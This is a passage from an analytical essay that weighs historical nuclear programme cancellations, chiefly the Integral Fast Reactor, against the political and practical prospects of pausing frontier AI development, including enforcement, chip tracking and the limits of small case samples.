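A disaster is the condition people mention most often, but the record is mixed. Fukushima changed German policy within days. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 did not end Clinch River, which Congress funded for another four years. The IFR ended without any recent accident. AI Impacts notes that opponents of a technology cite old accidents for decades, which may be because the accidents changed people's minds or because they are useful to people who had already made up their minds. The attack on Hugging Face has helped Sanders make his case but has not yet produced a majority.

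It helps local opponents that residents can see and hear a data centre, but the companies reportedly paused cryptography research that nobody outside could see. People can cite a foreign rival to argue either for continuing or for slowing down. Trump cites China as a reason to keep building AI, while some intelligence officials wanted the cryptography research to slow down because China might steal it.

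### How frontier AI differs from the reactor

Opponents of the IFR only had to block its funding for one year. Private companies pay for frontier AI, and they will continue unless Congress passes a law, the president signs it and the courts uphold it. German reactor owners won €2.4 billion in compensation after a decade of litigation, and AI companies would have much more money to spend on lawyers.

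AI also involves far more money than the ALMR did. In 1994 the ALMR took about one dollar in every 73,000 of American economic output. Nvidia's revenue, at its latest quarterly rate, equals roughly one dollar in every 70, though it sells to the whole world. The sums in AI have grown quickly. In 2023 AI Impacts put annual funding for all AI at around $100 billion, less than Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter.

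Hardly anyone outside Argonne lost anything on the day EBR-II shut down. By contrast, more than a billion people use AI, and many would notice at once if their model stopped working. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects restraint to become politically harder as people and armed forces come to depend on AI and the companies gain influence. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt.) Partly for this reason, he would let people keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous. Such a pause would resemble the IFR cancellation more than a recall of existing models would, because users would lose nothing at first, though they would later miss out on better models.

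The IFR's cancellation also lasted because nobody could quietly restart its one prototype. A halt on AI training would need continual enforcement, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a month today, five years of progress at the slowest rate would cut the number of chips to about 41 (10,000 ÷ 3^5), and two years at the fastest rate would cut it to about three. Inspectors can find 10,000 chips in one building much more easily than three in an office. Barnett would therefore restrict some AI research as well as large training runs, which is much more intrusive than anything Congress did to Argonne.

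For now, though, AI is more concentrated than the number of companies suggests. A few factories make nearly all the advanced chips, and most of the computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett wants governments to track chips and keep their production concentrated, so they can restrain AI later if they decide to. He says this would cost relatively little now.

That is a good argument, but similar ones have a poor record. The IFR's supporters also asked for a modest sum to keep an option open, in case uranium became scarce. GAO warned Congress in 1981 that restarting a cancelled breeder programme could take many years, and Congress cancelled Clinch River two years later. People rarely campaign to keep an option open, but Barnett's proposal may do better because it can attract people who want the chips tracked for other reasons, such as keeping them from China.

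Other countries also complicate an AI pause. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, describes how researchers draw warnings from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. According to one study it covers, rivals can't be expected to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The same objection would apply to an AI pause that began while the United States was ahead. The review also finds that a disruptive technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, although most of them fail. Cancelling the IFR required no treaty, because Congress could close an Idaho reactor whatever France or Russia did.

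In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas lists features that had helped one country or organisation give up a technology on its own: a long development path with uncertain rewards and no profitable uses along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike. The IFR had the first two in full. Maas thought all three were weak or absent for AI. Public dislike has probably grown since, as most Americans now say AI is developing too fast, but AI companies earn money from each new model and no single institution controls the work.

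### Predictions that could turn out wrong

A publicly funded AI programme with a small budget and few users, such as a federal scheme that lends computers to university researchers, could end much as the IFR did. If the president and one house of Congress want it gone, its managers are unlikely to save it by showing that closure costs as much as completion. Maas recounts a precedent from the same period, the early 1990s, when the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, dropped a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. The prediction would be wrong if several such programmes survived that kind of opposition for years, mainly because of their closing costs.

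Organisations can abandon AI projects for reasons that have little to do with the dangers of AI. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) used a database of incidents and a survey of practitioners to study AI systems that organisations had abandoned or decided not to build. They sorted the reasons into six groups, including ethical concerns, lack of resources and changes within the organisation, and found that many had nothing to do with ethics. A small public programme could be at risk as soon as its sponsor retired.

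Cost will probably matter more in a programme's last year. If officials certify that cancelling an AI project would cost more than its final payment, and the administration doesn't object to what the project makes, Congress will probably let it finish, as it did with the water-cooled reactor. If Congress cancelled the project anyway, that would suggest the 1996 votes depended on something else, such as the reactor's foreign customers.

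The Congress that sits from January 2027 to January 2029 is unlikely to pass a compulsory halt to private frontier training without a serious accident that voters notice, an agreement with China or the president's support. If it passed one without any of these, either public unease or the companies' own warnings would have proved much more powerful than the older cases suggest. A bill that leaves existing models in use should attract more votes than one that bans them. If Casar's narrower bill did no better than his original one, that would be evidence against this prediction.

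Local moratoria should become less common where data centres pay for their own power lines and keep the noise down. If counties keep extending their bans after securing both, residents probably object to AI itself more than the stated reasons suggest.

Companies will probably be most willing to hold back from work that earns them little, as they reportedly did with cryptography. If a leading company stopped training its main models for six months while its rivals continued, that would be strong evidence against this prediction, and perhaps the most surprising event on this list.

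### How much six cases can support

If each of the table's nine rows were a yes or no, there would be 512 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. Almost any pattern in the outcomes will match some row by chance. The cases also aren't independent. The IFR's opponents reused arguments that had worked against Clinch River, and Sanders is behind both the ban on superintelligence and the national bill on data centres. The three AI disputes aren't over yet.

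A bigger problem is that the three nuclear cases were chosen because they ended in cancellation. Suppose Congress reviews 100 programmes and cancels 20, and a hostile president opposed 15 of the 20 it cancelled and 60 of the 80 it kept. The president opposed three-quarters of each group, so the hostility made no difference, but someone who looked only at the cancelled programmes could mistake it for the cause. The water-cooled reactor is a useful comparison because it survived, but it is only one case.

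Much of the research on technological restraint has the same weakness of leaving out cases where nobody held back. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have gained from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Maas lists about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says that many need much more analysis. Without the cases where nobody held back, neither collection can show how often people resist a tempting technology.

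Maas argues that people are usually biased in the other direction. They remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones that states abandoned, such as radiological "death dust" or Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima. When they do remember an abandoned project, they tend to assume it could never have worked. He is probably right about popular memory, but some of his own examples invite the opposite mistake of overlooking technical limits. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars and a taste for touring, but petrol cars could also travel much farther on a tank than electric cars could on a charge.

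Sokolski points out that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States have all stopped operating commercial-sized breeder reactors. Those countries had very different politics, and France had no general objection to plutonium. Cheap uranium explains most of that pattern, even if restraint played no part. If it also explains the cancellation of the IFR in 1994, then the cancellation is evidence only that governments can stop a technology nobody wants to buy.

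Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives examples of technologies whose value was clearer. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of embryos, even without an explicit agreement. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think, and that slowing a technology down is fairly ordinary. Advocates of a halt still make this argument. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, adds that the United States strictly regulates dozens of industries and that every state licenses hairdressers.

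Licensing a trade is a long way from halting it. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* gives a better example, in which someone in 1978 is told that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. That is slightly wrong, because companies completed dozens of previously ordered reactors in the 1980s. But new orders did stop for decades while the rest of the economy grew. For AI, the equivalent would be a long period in which companies kept running their existing models but did not start training larger ones.

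Some people in the industry think any such attempt is futile. In 2025 Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argued that physics and economic incentives largely fix which technologies people develop and in what order. Its founders pointed to simultaneous inventions, such as the two telephone patents filed within hours of each other. Luke Drago, co-founder of another AI company, replied in *Technocalvinism* that societies can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that somebody will discover a technology once the conditions are right, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone will pay to develop it for the next 30 years, which is what Congress was deciding about breeders.

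AI Impacts is more cautious than Grace about what the examples prove. It estimates that using geoengineering to limit global warming could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. But no company could collect most of that benefit, so perhaps nobody was strongly tempted. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show much resistance to temptation, and it expects AI's benefits to be easier to capture. It also warns that nuclear risks grow with the number of plants, whereas one sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone. A halt that stopped most AI companies might therefore achieve very little, even though closing most of the world's reactors would remove most of the nuclear risk.

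The best evidence about halting frontier AI would come from a case where a government stopped a profitable business. Of the three nuclear cases, only Germany's comes close, and even there the companies could earn more from their coal and gas plants after the reactors closed.
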